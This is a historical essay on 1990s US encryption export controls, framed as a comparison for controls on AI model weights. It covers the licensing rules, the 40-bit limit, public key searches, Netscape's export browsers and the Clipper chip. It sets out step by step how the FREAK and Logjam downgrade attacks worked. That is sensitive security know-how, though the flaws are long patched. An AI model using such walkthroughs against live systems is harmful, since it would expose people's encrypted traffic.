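# US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, why they failed, and what they imply for AI model weights

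## Encryption, and the rules that treated it as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and after the Second World War the United States controlled the export of cipher equipment under the same rules as tanks and firearms. Those rules stayed in place when encryption became ordinary software. Until the end of 1996, an American company generally needed an arms licence from the State Department to sell a strong encryption program abroad. The Commerce Department then took over, and in 2000 it dropped most of the restrictions.

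The episode is now a common comparison in arguments about AI. Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, are also stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy and send. Since 2025, the United States has again had to ask whether it can keep such a file from leaving the country.

### Keys and key length

Suppose a firm wants to send its overseas branch the single word SELL. It moves every letter three places along the alphabet and transmits VHOO, and the branch shifts the letters back. Shifting letters is the cipher, and three is the key, the secret number needed to unscramble the message. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try shifting back by one place, which gives UGNN, then by two, which gives TFMM, then by three, which gives SELL. The alphabet allows only 25 shifts, so he will find the message within a few minutes at most. Trying every possible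 key is called a brute-force search.

Computer ciphers work on binary digits (bits) instead of letters, and the key is a long binary number. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion, which makes the longer key about 65,000 times harder to break, as Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002). A machine that could try every 40-bit key in a month would need more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key. The person using the longer key hardly notices the difference, so key length can decide whether an outsider reads a message or gives up.

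Key length determines how secure a cipher is only if the cipher has no other weakness. VHOO keeps the double letter of SELL, a clue an eavesdropper can spot without trying any keys, and a badly designed computer cipher can leak information in subtler ways. In *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996), Altman and McGlone, two lawyers who advised companies on these rules, treated longer keys as more secure while conceding that this was "not necessarily true". Most of the argument over exports in the 1990s also used key length as shorthand for security.

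The firm and its branch must also agree on the number three beforehand, over a channel the eavesdropper cannot hear. Every shared-key cipher has this drawback. An army can manage by sending a courier with a code book, but that is impractical for a shop that wants to take card payments from strangers.

Public-key cryptography removes the need for the courier. Each user has two matched keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. As the Congressional Research Service noted in *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), a briefing for members of Congress, this suits large open networks such as the internet, whose users often don't already know one another. The same keys can produce a digital signature, which the owner creates with the private key and anyone can check with the public one.

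Public-key systems need much longer keys than shared-key systems for the same protection, because an attacker does not have to try every private key. The attacker can instead find the private key by solving a mathematical problem based on the public key. In the best-known system, that problem is finding the factors of a very large number. Diffie and Landau equate the strength of a 64-bit shared key with that of a public key of about 650 bits.

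### What the NSA stood to lose

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the American government, and much of its work involves reading encrypted messages without the key. The NSA passes the results to military commanders and policymakers, often at short notice. In *Brief for the Appellees*, a filing in a mid-1990s court case, Justice Department lawyers Hunger, Holder and colleagues argued that many foreign intelligence targets already used encryption. The stronger the algorithm, they said, the more likely it was that the agency could not read a message at all, or could do so only with prohibitive time and effort.

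The amount of encrypted traffic mattered as well as the strength of the encryption. Diffie and Landau point out that an interception system has to determine in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, so any encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier. A cipher that takes a month to break prevents this sorting about as well as one that takes a thousand years. The NSA therefore had reason to care about both the cipher machines of foreign armies and the office software of ordinary foreign companies.

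Outsiders can't easily judge how much intelligence was at stake. The Justice Department's account rests largely on a declaration by William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, had examined the policy a few years earlier, but noted in a footnote to *Communications Privacy* (1993) that it had not evaluated whether the security concerns were valid. Congress was weighing the software industry's lost sales, which companies could estimate in public, against intelligence losses that only the NSA could see.

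Inside the United States, anyone could use or sell encryption of any strength, so the government could restrict only exports. Altman and McGlone call export controls the NSA's only effective means of limiting the encryption used overseas, though the controls did not reach products that foreigners developed themselves.

### The licensing system

The legal basis for the controls was the Arms Export Control Act, which prohibits exporting a "defense article" without a licence. The Act doesn't define the term. It leaves the President to designate defense articles, and the President had delegated that job to the State Department. Section 38(h) bars courts from reviewing a designation.

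The State Department applied the Act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The core of these rules was the Munitions List, a catalogue of items that needed a licence to leave the country. Firearms were in Category I and tanks in Category VII. Encryption was in Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment", which covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", whether it was written for military or commercial use.

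By the mid-1990s ITAR had nine exceptions to this, which put certain products under the Commerce Department. They covered products such as cash machines, password checks, pay-television decoders and programs that could prove a message was unaltered without hiding its contents. The exceptions all depended on the encryption's purpose rather than its strength, but Altman and McGlone warned exporters that officials would ask about strength anyway, because unusually strong encryption in a simple product suggested some other purpose.

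An exporter unsure whether the Munitions List covered a product could file a "commodity jurisdiction" request, a letter to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls describing the product's design, development and use. When a graduate student filed one in June 1992, the office consulted the Commerce and Defense Departments and answered in about seven weeks, according to Judge Patel, who later heard his lawsuit (*Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, 1996). An applicant who disliked the answer could appeal to more senior officials in the State Department. Applicants had few options after that, because the government maintained that the bar on judicial review of the list also covered rulings on individual products, and a district court agreed.

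Exporters could still sell a listed product abroad if they obtained a licence. Officials considered the buyer, the stated use, and the sale's implications for foreign policy and national security. The State Department approved some strong products, including certain exports of software with the 56-bit federal standard cipher to banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. But a company that hoped to sell a program in shops around the world could not name its buyers in advance, so the licence requirement came close to a ban.

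The NSA's formal role, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, was to advise on the national security effects of an export and to help with the technical question of whether an item belonged on the list. In practice its advice usually settled the matter. GAO found that the agency influenced both which list a product went on and whether a listed product got its licence, and Altman and McGlone wrote that the State Department relied on it "almost entirely". In every override they mention, the NSA recommended approval and the State Department refused, often because the customer was in China.

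The Commerce Department ran a separate, milder system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These covered "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses and include trucks, clothing and copying machines. Diffie and Landau observe that little international trade would remain if officials blocked every sale that might help an unfriendly army. The Commerce Department therefore weighed military risk against foreign availability, meaning whether equivalent products were available outside the United States. The Arms Export Control Act did not require officials to consider foreign availability, so an American company could show that a foreign rival sold an equivalent program over the counter and still have no legal claim to a licence for its own. Software companies wanted their products on the Commerce Department's list for this reason.

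### What counted as an export

ITAR needed a broader definition of export for software and knowledge than for a tank, whose departure from the country is easy to identify. Patel quotes the two definitions that mattered most. The first covered sending or taking a defense article out of the United States "in any manner". The second covered disclosing technical data, meaning the information needed to design, build or operate a defense article, to a foreign person. The disclosure could be oral or visual, and it counted as an export whether it took place abroad or inside the United States.

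Lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States a deemed export. Altman and McGlone explained that foreign nationals included anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, such as an engineer on an ordinary work visa. An American programmer could have exported a controlled product by explaining its inner workings to a Canadian colleague at the next desk. Altman and McGlone also describe an engineer who absent-mindedly leaves the country with floppy disks in a coat pocket and has possibly broken the law, though by 1996 ITAR had an exemption for citizens who took encryption products abroad temporarily.

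The same definitions covered online publication, because a reader in another country could fetch whatever an American had put on a public server. The Congressional Research Service noted that people without a licence could be penalised for discussing advances in cryptography over computer networks with foreign participants, or at conferences in the United States that foreigners attended. The Commerce Department kept this approach when it took over the rules, and treated a law professor's plan to put encryption programs on his own website as an export.

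The rules exempted technical data that was in the public domain, such as material in bookshops and libraries, and technical data on the scientific and mathematical principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The State Department held that encryption software was not technical data but a defense article, like a rifle, so a program remained controlled even after it was published. A professor could lecture on the mathematics of a well-known cipher without permission, but she needed a licence to give a foreign student a disk with a working version.

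### The disputes of the 1970s

These rules caused little friction while nearly everyone who worked on cryptography worked for a government. That changed in the 1970s, partly through IBM, which finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971. When the federal government sought a standard cipher for its unclassified data, IBM offered a version with a 56-bit key, reportedly after discussions with the NSA. The shorter key reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of more than a billion trillion. The NSA certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the revised cipher had no statistical or mathematical weakness, and the government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Critics suspected that the NSA had wanted a cipher it could still break, since manufacturers would build the standard into equipment sold worldwide.

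Academics were the other source of trouble. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie (of Diffie and Landau) and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, and within about a year three researchers at MIT devised a practical system, RSA, named after their initials. The NSA was already uneasy about university work. Altman and McGlone cite an earlier law review article for the claim that the agency tried in 1975 to stop all federal grants for cryptology research.

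In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warned the institute that a coming symposium with papers on cryptography might break the arms rules. This was plausible on a literal reading of ITAR, because foreigners would attend. The symposium went ahead, but speakers and their universities now had to consider whether a conference talk could be an illegal arms export.

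According to Diffie and Landau, the NSA also wanted a broader power over cryptography, similar to the one the government claimed over atomic energy. The government claimed that certain atomic energy information was "born classified", secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whoever that person worked for. The NSA hoped, they write, that a committee of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, would recommend legal limits on cryptography research and publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion on the security implications. Diffie and Landau call the effort a dramatic failure. Diffie was involved in the dispute, but their judgment seems right, because researchers faced no penalty for ignoring the NSA's opinion.

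In their telling, the government learned that it could still control deployment even though it could not control research. It did not need to stop a mathematician from publishing a cipher if it could keep companies from building the cipher into products used around the world. It used both export licences and official standards to do this. In 1982 the civilian standards agency now known as NIST began work on a federal public-key standard, then dropped the project at the NSA's request, as GAO later established. The public-key standard that NIST finally proposed in 1991 used an NSA algorithm that could verify who had sent a message but, because of NSA and FBI concerns, could not keep the message private.

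### Civilian demand

For decades these rules cost American business very little, because cipher equipment had few private customers at home and fewer abroad. Altman and McGlone estimate that as late as the mid-1980s, export controls on encryption affected only a handful of products and companies. Ten years later, the controls affected virtually every high-technology company in the country.

The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional advisory body, published *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* in 1995. The report describes how computing had moved from large machines in special rooms, which specialists could lock, to networked desktop computers. The internet by then had host computers in more than 85 countries. Locked rooms could no longer protect the data, so the protection had to travel with it, which in practice meant encryption. In 1992 the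 director of the CIA had also told a House subcommittee that the communications and computer systems of American industry were attractive targets for foreign intelligence services. The Software Publishers Association put the potential American share of the foreign market for mass-market software with encryption at $3 billion to $5 billion a year by 1997. The demand was real, although this figure came from a trade body arguing its own case.

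It was also impossible to tell commercial demand for encryption from military demand by looking at the product. Diffie and Landau wrote that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar funds transfer is "indistinguishable from one adequate to protect a top-secret message".

In a review of the Munitions List that followed a 1990 executive order, the State Department proposed to transfer control over exports of mass-market programs with encryption to the Commerce Department, in part because it believed that nobody could control the export of products so widely available. The NSA objected on national security grounds and won. In July 1992 the State Department offered the industry a smaller concession, a fast procedure for moving mass-market programs off the Munitions List if they met certain criteria, chiefly a key of no more than 40 bits.

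## The 40-bit limit on exported software

### The 1992 arrangement

The fast procedure resulted from an agreement between the NSA and the Software Publishers Association. Representative Mel Levine, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill to let companies export any encryption program on general sale. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the NSA agreed to a compromise only after the bill was introduced, and dates the agreement to 17 July.

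The agreement covered two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, both owned by RSA Data Security, the California company that sold the MIT researchers' public-key system. If a mass-market program used one of them with a 40-bit key, officials would review it in seven or fifteen days, far faster than an ordinary request, and pass it to the Commerce Department. Companies still had to submit their programs before selling them abroad, though Altman and McGlone had met people who mistakenly believed that 40-bit products were exempt from licensing requirements. Mass-market programs using 56-bit DES still could not be exported.

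The software companies also won the right to meet the NSA twice a year to ask for a higher limit, and they expected it to rise. It was still 40 bits in 1996, when the general counsel of Lotus, testifying to a House committee for the Business Software Alliance (BSA), complained that the administration had committed itself in 1992 to regular increases in key length.

RC2 and RC4 were trade secrets, so independent cryptographers could not examine them. *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel's report on the deal, quotes Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, who inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or knew how to break these two ciphers. The 40-bit key was short enough that the NSA hardly needed a secret weakness. The deal was also of little use to companies with their own ciphers. The computer maker NeXT had developed one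 stronger than 40-bit RC4 and now had little prospect of exporting it.

John Gilmore, a programmer and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had obtained a draft a month before the deal. Gilmore (1992), *PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement*, is a message to developers of PEM, a planned standard for private email. In it he predicted that people would build an "insecure" subset of the standard around the exportable ciphers, giving users an illusion of security. He wanted the developers to write the software in a freer country instead. PEM never caught on, but something close to what he predicted happened to the web.

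The arrangement limited public keys too. Public-key encryption is slow, so most programs use it only to send a new shared key, then encrypt the message with that key and a faster cipher such as RC4. An eavesdropper needs to break only the public-key encryption or the faster cipher, not both, as Eric (1994) pointed out in *Thoughts on 15 day CJ crypto*, a mailing-list post signed with a first name only. Automatic approval limited RSA keys to 512 bits and RC4 keys to 40 bits. Most people considered 512 bits adequate at the time, and the RSA limit attracted little attention until much later.

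### Two editions of one browser

Most people encountered the limit through their web browser. Netscape, which made Navigator, the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed the SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) protocol to protect card numbers and other data sent to websites. In the opening handshake of an SSL connection, the browser sends a list of the ciphers it can use, and the website's server picks one. The browser then uses the server's public key to send the material for a shared key.

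Netscape produced two editions of its browser. The American edition could use 128-bit shared keys and RSA keys of 1,024 bits or more, while the international edition was limited to 40-bit shared keys and 512-bit RSA keys. The international browser could still connect to an American website because the two ends negotiated which encryption to use, but the connection was only as strong as the weaker end allowed. Server software therefore included the export modes, since an online shop that refused them would have turned away most foreign customers.

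In the early export mode for RC4, the browser still made a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so only 40 stayed secret. The public bits changed with every session, which prevented an attacker from computing one lookup table in advance and using it against everyone.

Americans were free to use the strong version, but Netscape had to keep it from foreigners, and downloading it was enough trouble that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international version. In practice, the export rule made domestic web traffic less secure.

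### How long a 40-bit key lasts

Suppose an attacker has 100 machines that can each test a million keys a second. Together they could try all 2^40 (1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys in about three hours, and on average they would find the right one in half that time. The same machines would need about 23 years to try every 56-bit key.

The attacker also has to recognise the right key. This is easy in a web session because parts of the traffic are predictable. In early SSL, for example, the server's reply included an encrypted copy of data that the browser had just sent unencrypted. A program could decrypt that reply with each candidate key and stop when the expected data appeared.

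Computers can split a brute-force search by each testing a separate share of the keys, so twice as many machines finish in about half the time. This made idle office and university computers a serious threat. At the time of the 1992 deal, RSA Data Security's president, Jim Bidzos, expected the biggest danger to come from engineers using their employers' computers at night. According to Garfinkel's report, breaking a 40-bit RC4 key would take a year on a computer running 100 million instructions a second (100 MIPS), or 100 MIPS-years of work.

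### The public searches

When the arrangement began, nobody outside government had publicly carried out such a search on a real product. Hal Finney belonged to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who saw encryption as a protection against governments. In July 1995 he posted a recording of a Netscape session in export mode and challenged readers to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, who worked on parallel processing at INRIA, the French national computer science institute, and did cryptography as a hobby, took up the challenge. According to *press conf* (Doligez 1995), his page of answers to journalists, a group had announced a joint effort but had not started after two weeks, so he counted the machines he could use at INRIA and two Paris colleges and calculated that they would need at most 15 days.

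Doligez used 112 machines, some of them quite old, and found the key in eight days, after searching almost exactly half of the possible keys. Together, the machines tested roughly 850,000 keys a second. He put the computing effort at about 100 MIPS-years, the same as the 1992 estimate, and thought that 30 of his fastest workstations, at a little over $10,000 each, could have done the job in the same time. The program was easy to write, and much of the cipher code came from existing programs.

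Another team had beaten him by about two hours. David Byers in Sweden and Eric Young in Australia, working with Adam Back in Britain, had split the keys in half. Andy (1995) reports in *SSL challenge -- broken !*, posted to the list the next day, that Byers's machine, a MasPar parallel computer, tested 1.4 million keys a second and could have covered all of them by itself in about nine days. The key lay about one percent below the point where Young had begun counting upwards, so Byers reached it only at the end of his half.

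Netscape defended its browser by pointing to the work needed to break each message. "He used 120 computers for 8 days just to crack one message," a spokeswoman told Newsbytes (1995), and the next message would take as long. Doligez agreed about the work required. He had broken a single session that used the weakest algorithm in SSL, and he considered the protocol itself sound, with the American export regulations the only known flaw. He thought the browser was still safe enough for card numbers, which customers already handed to shop clerks, but not for a bank password.

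The weak part of Netscape's argument was the price per message, which fell quickly. Netscape had put the computing time for one session at $10,000 or more. In late August a group of cypherpunks pooled machines over the internet and solved a second challenge in under 32 hours. That December, according to an InfoWorld item relayed by Weld Pond (1995) in *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?*, a Massachusetts company called Integrated Computing Engines broke a session on a single $83,000 computer and put the cost at $584 a session. The company was selling the computer, so the figure was partly advertising, but it used the same method as Doligez.

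That autumn, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, found a flaw in Netscape's browser that was unrelated to key length. The browser generated its keys from predictable information, such as the time of day. They could find a session key in a few hours at most on one workstation, and a 128-bit key was no safer than a 40-bit one. Netscape could fix this flaw in a new release, but it could not lawfully give foreign customers longer keys.

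In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking a series of messages encrypted with keys of different lengths. It hoped to show how secure each length was, and it had an interest in selling stronger ciphers abroad. Goldberg won the $1,000 prize for the 40-bit key on the first day by decrypting the message "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported that about 250 idle Berkeley workstations had tested 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one in just under three and a half hours. They had covered about a third of the possible keys, and at that speed would have finished the rest by the evening.

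A group organised by Germano Caronni and other students in Zurich found the same key only minutes after Goldberg, using about 1,200 machines, according to a survey of these searches by Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist. The Zurich group then found the key to the 48-bit message after trying 162 trillion keys in 13 days on more than 5,000 computers, according to a press release forwarded by Chislenko (1997) in *48 bit challenge broken*. That is 58 percent of the possible keys, slightly more than the half that such a search needs on average.

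### From 48 bits to 56

The 56-bit messages were the politically important ones because the software industry wanted to export DES, the 56-bit standard, and the administration was then prepared to compromise at that length. Rules in the Federal Register (1996) allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that let someone other than the user recover the key.

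A volunteer project called DESCHALL broke RSA's DES message in June 1997, after 96 days. Its members ran a small program on their own computers, as many as 14,000 in a day, and an ordinary Pentium PC found the key after the project had tried about a quarter of the possibilities. A senior Justice Department official later cited the thousands of computers and months of work as a sign of how hard DES was for the police to break, an argument similar to the one Netscape had made to its customers in 1995. Critics replied that the project had no budget.

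In October 1997 another volunteer network, later called distributed.net, took about 250 days to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in RC5, a newer cipher from RSA. The New York Times (1997) reported that the network had attracted tens of thousands of people by promising $1,000 of the prize to whoever found the key. It added that a company could still feel secure using 56 bits to protect the next day's earnings announcement, but would want something stronger for the formula for Coca-Cola. In early 1998 the network broke RSA's next DES message in only 39 days.

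All these searches used general-purpose computers, which leave most of their circuitry idle when they test keys. The EFF wanted to find out what a purpose-built machine could do. Gilmore led the project, and Paul Kocher's company Cryptography Research designed the machine with a hardware firm, Advanced Wireless Technologies. It contained 1,856 custom chips, each with 24 units that only tested DES keys, and an ordinary PC divided the keys among them. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, more than 3,000 times the speed of Goldberg's 250 workstations, and could try every DES key in about nine days.

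In July 1998 the machine solved RSA's third DES message in 56 hours. It had cost less than $250,000, and the EFF published the complete design as a book so that others could check it or build their own. Six months later the machine and distributed.net together broke another DES message in just over 22 hours.

### How long a key should be

Cryptographers made the strongest case against 40 bits before most of these searches took place. In November 1995 seven of them, including Diffie and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, met for a day in Chicago. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) calculated what a search would cost different kinds of attacker, assuming a cipher with no flaws, so that only the number of keys mattered.

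"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) reported that a $200 programmable chip could test 30 million DES keys a second, about 1,000 times as many as a PC. Mounted on a $400 card, the chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at a cost of eight cents per key if the card was kept busy for three years. Custom chips were faster and cost even less per key, but the buyer had to be able to pay for their design.

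| Attacker | Budget | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key | Length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using idle computers | Almost nothing | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business, programmable chips | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department, custom chips | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
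| Large company, custom chips | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency, custom chips | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The last row helps explain why the NSA fought so hard over 16 bits. At 0.0002 seconds a key, the agency could sort encrypted traffic as it passed, but at 12 seconds it could read only the messages it singled out. This is an inference from the cost estimates of Blaze and colleagues, who had no inside knowledge of NSA equipment.

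"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection against the best-funded attackers. It estimated that an attacker with $300 million of custom chips would need about 70 days and $19 million to find one 75-bit key, which very few secrets would justify. Computing power for a given price doubled about every 18 months, and each doubling let an attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time for the same money. To cover 20 years of doubling, the paper added about 14 bits, rounded up, and recommended 90-bit keys for new systems. The government's own escrowed standard from the same period, the subject of the next section, used 80-bit keys.

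Blaze and colleagues saw no commercial reason to make separate products with weak encryption for ordinary messages and strong encryption for important ones, because longer keys put almost no extra burden on users. Exporters made the weak versions only because of the export rules.

The report had interested parties behind it, since the Business Software Alliance paid for the meeting and several members of the group worked for companies that sold security products. It also wrongly credits the Netscape break to two graduate students at the École Polytechnique, an error that Doligez had been complaining about in the newspapers. Neither point affects the arithmetic, which the EFF's machine later tested. According to the table, $300,000 of custom chips should find a DES key in three hours. The EFF's machine cost a little less and took four and a half days on average, which makes it about thirty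 times slower for the money. The 1996 figures had allowed little for design, circuit boards and cabinets. Even so, the EFF, a charity, had taken only days to break a cipher that the government still described as strong.

The industry's own remedy looks modest by comparison. The Lotus lawyer who testified in 1996 asked for immediate permission to export 56-bit products, followed by a "Cost of Cracking Adjustment" of two bits every three years, which would only keep pace with faster computers. If officials had applied that adjustment to the original 40-bit limit from 1992, the limit would have been about 43 bits when Goldberg won his prize, and his search would have taken about a day instead of an afternoon.

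### Lotus Notes and the step-up certificates

Companies with large foreign customers did not want to wait for the limit to change. In January 1996, Lotus announced a compromise with the NSA for Notes, its program for email and shared documents, which many governments and corporations used. The international edition would encrypt each message with a 64-bit key and attach 24 of the key's bits, encrypted with the NSA's public key. The agency could decrypt those 24 bits and search for the remaining 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64.

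For most users this was an improvement. The additional 24 bits made trying every key nearly 17 million times as much work, so Goldberg's workstations would have needed about 21,000 years. Lotus could also argue that its customers lost nothing to the NSA, which could already read 40-bit messages. But the scheme depended on one private key, and anyone who stole it or obtained it from the agency would face only 40 bits of protection in every international copy of Notes.

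The arrangement was public, but many customers had not noticed it. In November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet caused a scandal by reporting that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were using the international edition. Foreign governments were unlikely to welcome a product that gave another country's intelligence agency an advantage in decrypting their mail, even if it protected them better against everyone else.

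The government allowed a different exception for banks, because their customers were about to send account passwords over the web and 40-bit encryption was clearly inadequate. From 1997, Netscape and Microsoft offered a system that Netscape called International Step-Up and Microsoft called Server-Gated Cryptography. It relied on certificates, the signed statements with which companies such as VeriSign vouch that a public key belongs to a particular website. An approved bank could buy a special certificate. An international browser first connected with 40-bit encryption, then renegotiated the connection at 128 bits if it received this certificate.

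The certificate could unlock 128-bit encryption only because Netscape and Microsoft had already built it into the browsers they exported and locked it. Programmers outside the United States soon wrote add-ons that removed the lock for every website. Meanwhile, the government widened the list of approved customers, adding online merchants, health organisations and insurers in 1999.

The special certificates lost their purpose when the rules changed in January 2000, but some certificate companies kept selling them for years, often at a premium, to websites that wanted to serve visitors with old export browsers. This kept those browsers in use, with all their other security holes.

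### What the export modes left behind

New browsers quickly abandoned the 40-bit limit, but servers often kept the code for it because some visitors still used old software and administrators saw no difference when they left a weak mode on. In 2015 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker could interfere with the negotiation in which a browser and a server choose their encryption. The usual view had been that the old code was harmless, because a modern browser and a modern server would always agree on stronger encryption.

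By then the 512-bit public key had become the weakest part of the old export deal. In August 1999 a team led by Herman te Riele, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had factored a 512-bit RSA number. CWI's *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization* put the work at about 35 years of computing time, spread over some 300 workstations and PCs. Keys of that size then protected 95 percent of electronic commerce, according to *RSA-155 factored last weekend* (Hirschfeld 1999), a copy of the institute's press release. By 2015 anyone could factor a 512-bit key in about eight hours on rented Amazon computers, for roughly $100.

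The attack called FREAK, short for "Factoring RSA Export Keys", became public in March 2015. Researchers at INRIA, where Doligez had worked on his search twenty years earlier, found it together with colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere. The attacker has to control some point between the browser and the website, such as a wireless router in a café, and proceeds as follows:

1. The browser sends its list of ciphers, all of them strong. The attacker replaces the list with a request for the RSA export mode.
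2. The server, which still supports that mode, replies with a temporary 512-bit public key and signs it with its real key.
3. The browser should reject this key, since it never asked for one. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted it.
4. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both sides will derive their shared key. The attacker, having factored the weak key, reads the secret and can then forge the final messages in which the two sides check that nobody has altered the handshake.

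The attacker could factor the key in advance, because many servers generated one temporary export key at startup and reused it until the next restart, which could be weeks later. Factoring took eight hours, far too long to do while a visitor waited for a page to load, but the factored key could then be used against every vulnerable visitor. The error in step 3 was in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind Android's browser, and also in Apple's and Microsoft's own software.

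At the time of the announcement, University of Michigan scans found that about 26 percent of servers offering encrypted web connections still accepted export RSA keys. The share was about 37 percent among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and just under 10 percent among the million most popular sites. The NSA's public website was one of the popular sites that still accepted the keys.

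Logjam followed in May. It attacks Diffie-Hellman key exchange, an alternative to RSA in which the two sides agree on a shared secret by calculating with a public prime number. The export rules had limited this prime to 512 bits as well. The attacker again changes the browser's request to ask for the export version, and the server replies with weak numbers under a genuine signature. This time the flaw was in the design of the protocol rather than the browser's code. The signature covered the numbers but not the mode they belonged to, so a browser that had asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman could not tell that the server was answering an export request. The only quick remedy was for browsers to refuse short primes.

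*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015), which described the attack, also showed how to carry it out while the visitor waited. Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and servers all over the world used the same few primes because these came with their software. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 percent used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular domains were vulnerable to the attack.

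The discoverers of FREAK knew of no case in which criminals had used it, though a victim would have noticed nothing unusual. Browser makers fixed their software within weeks, and administrators switched off the export modes, fifteen years after the rule requiring them had ended. The export controls had never covered Americans using American browsers to visit American websites, but they were among the people at risk.

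## The Clipper chip and government-held keys

The 40-bit limit kept exported messages readable by making the key easy to find. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed another arrangement, usually called key escrow, in which people could use a strong cipher as long as a third party stored a copy of the key and gave it to the government when the law required. The first version depended on a chip called Clipper.

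### AT&T's telephone

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same box. It used DES, with a new key for each call. Matt Blaze was then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. According to his *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), officials worried that criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement that let the government decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the DES model. In return the government promised to buy a large number of the new boxes, and the plan in February 1993 was for AT&T to have 9,000 ready by April.

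The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the initiative a "voluntary program". A White House (1993) directive told the Attorney General to buy the devices with money from the Justice Department's asset forfeiture fund, which holds the proceeds of confiscated property. Officials hoped AT&T would be the first of many companies to adopt the chip, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023).

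The government offered industry an 80-bit cipher that companies could export, at a time when the fast export procedure for mass-market software stopped at 40 bits. Blaze calls the offer a carrot alongside the stick of the arms rules. The early terms were less generous than that, because the chips stayed under ITAR and officials would decide on licences case by case, for American companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad.

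### Inside the chip

Clipper used Skipjack, a shared-key cipher that the NSA had designed. Its 80-bit keys gave about 17 million times as many possibilities as DES. The NSA kept the algorithm secret and allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips, so nobody could write a software version. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) made the system a voluntary federal standard. In that notice, NIST explained that the algorithm was secret because anyone who knew it could build devices without the escrow feature. A small panel of civilian experts had examined Skipjack, but other cryptographers could not. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse engineer the chip.

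Every chip left the factory with its own serial number and permanent 80-bit key, called the unit key. Two federal agencies each stored one 80-bit component of that key, and combining the two components bit by bit produced the unit key. One component alone revealed nothing, because every possible unit key remained equally likely. If each agency had instead stored 40 of the key's bits, a corrupt official at one of them would have had to try at most 2^40 keys to find the rest.

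When two Clipper telephones connected, they agreed on a new session key for the call. The sending chip then transmitted a three-part, 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the sending chip | 32 bits | Tells investigators which unit key to ask for |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Opens the call once investigators have the unit key |
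| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

The chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. A wiretap would then run as follows:

1. Investigators record the call and the access field, and decrypt the field with the family key. This gives them the serial number.
2. They send the serial number and proof of their legal authority to the two agencies, and each agency returns its component.
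3. They combine the components into the unit key and use it to decrypt the session key.
4. They decrypt the call with the session key.

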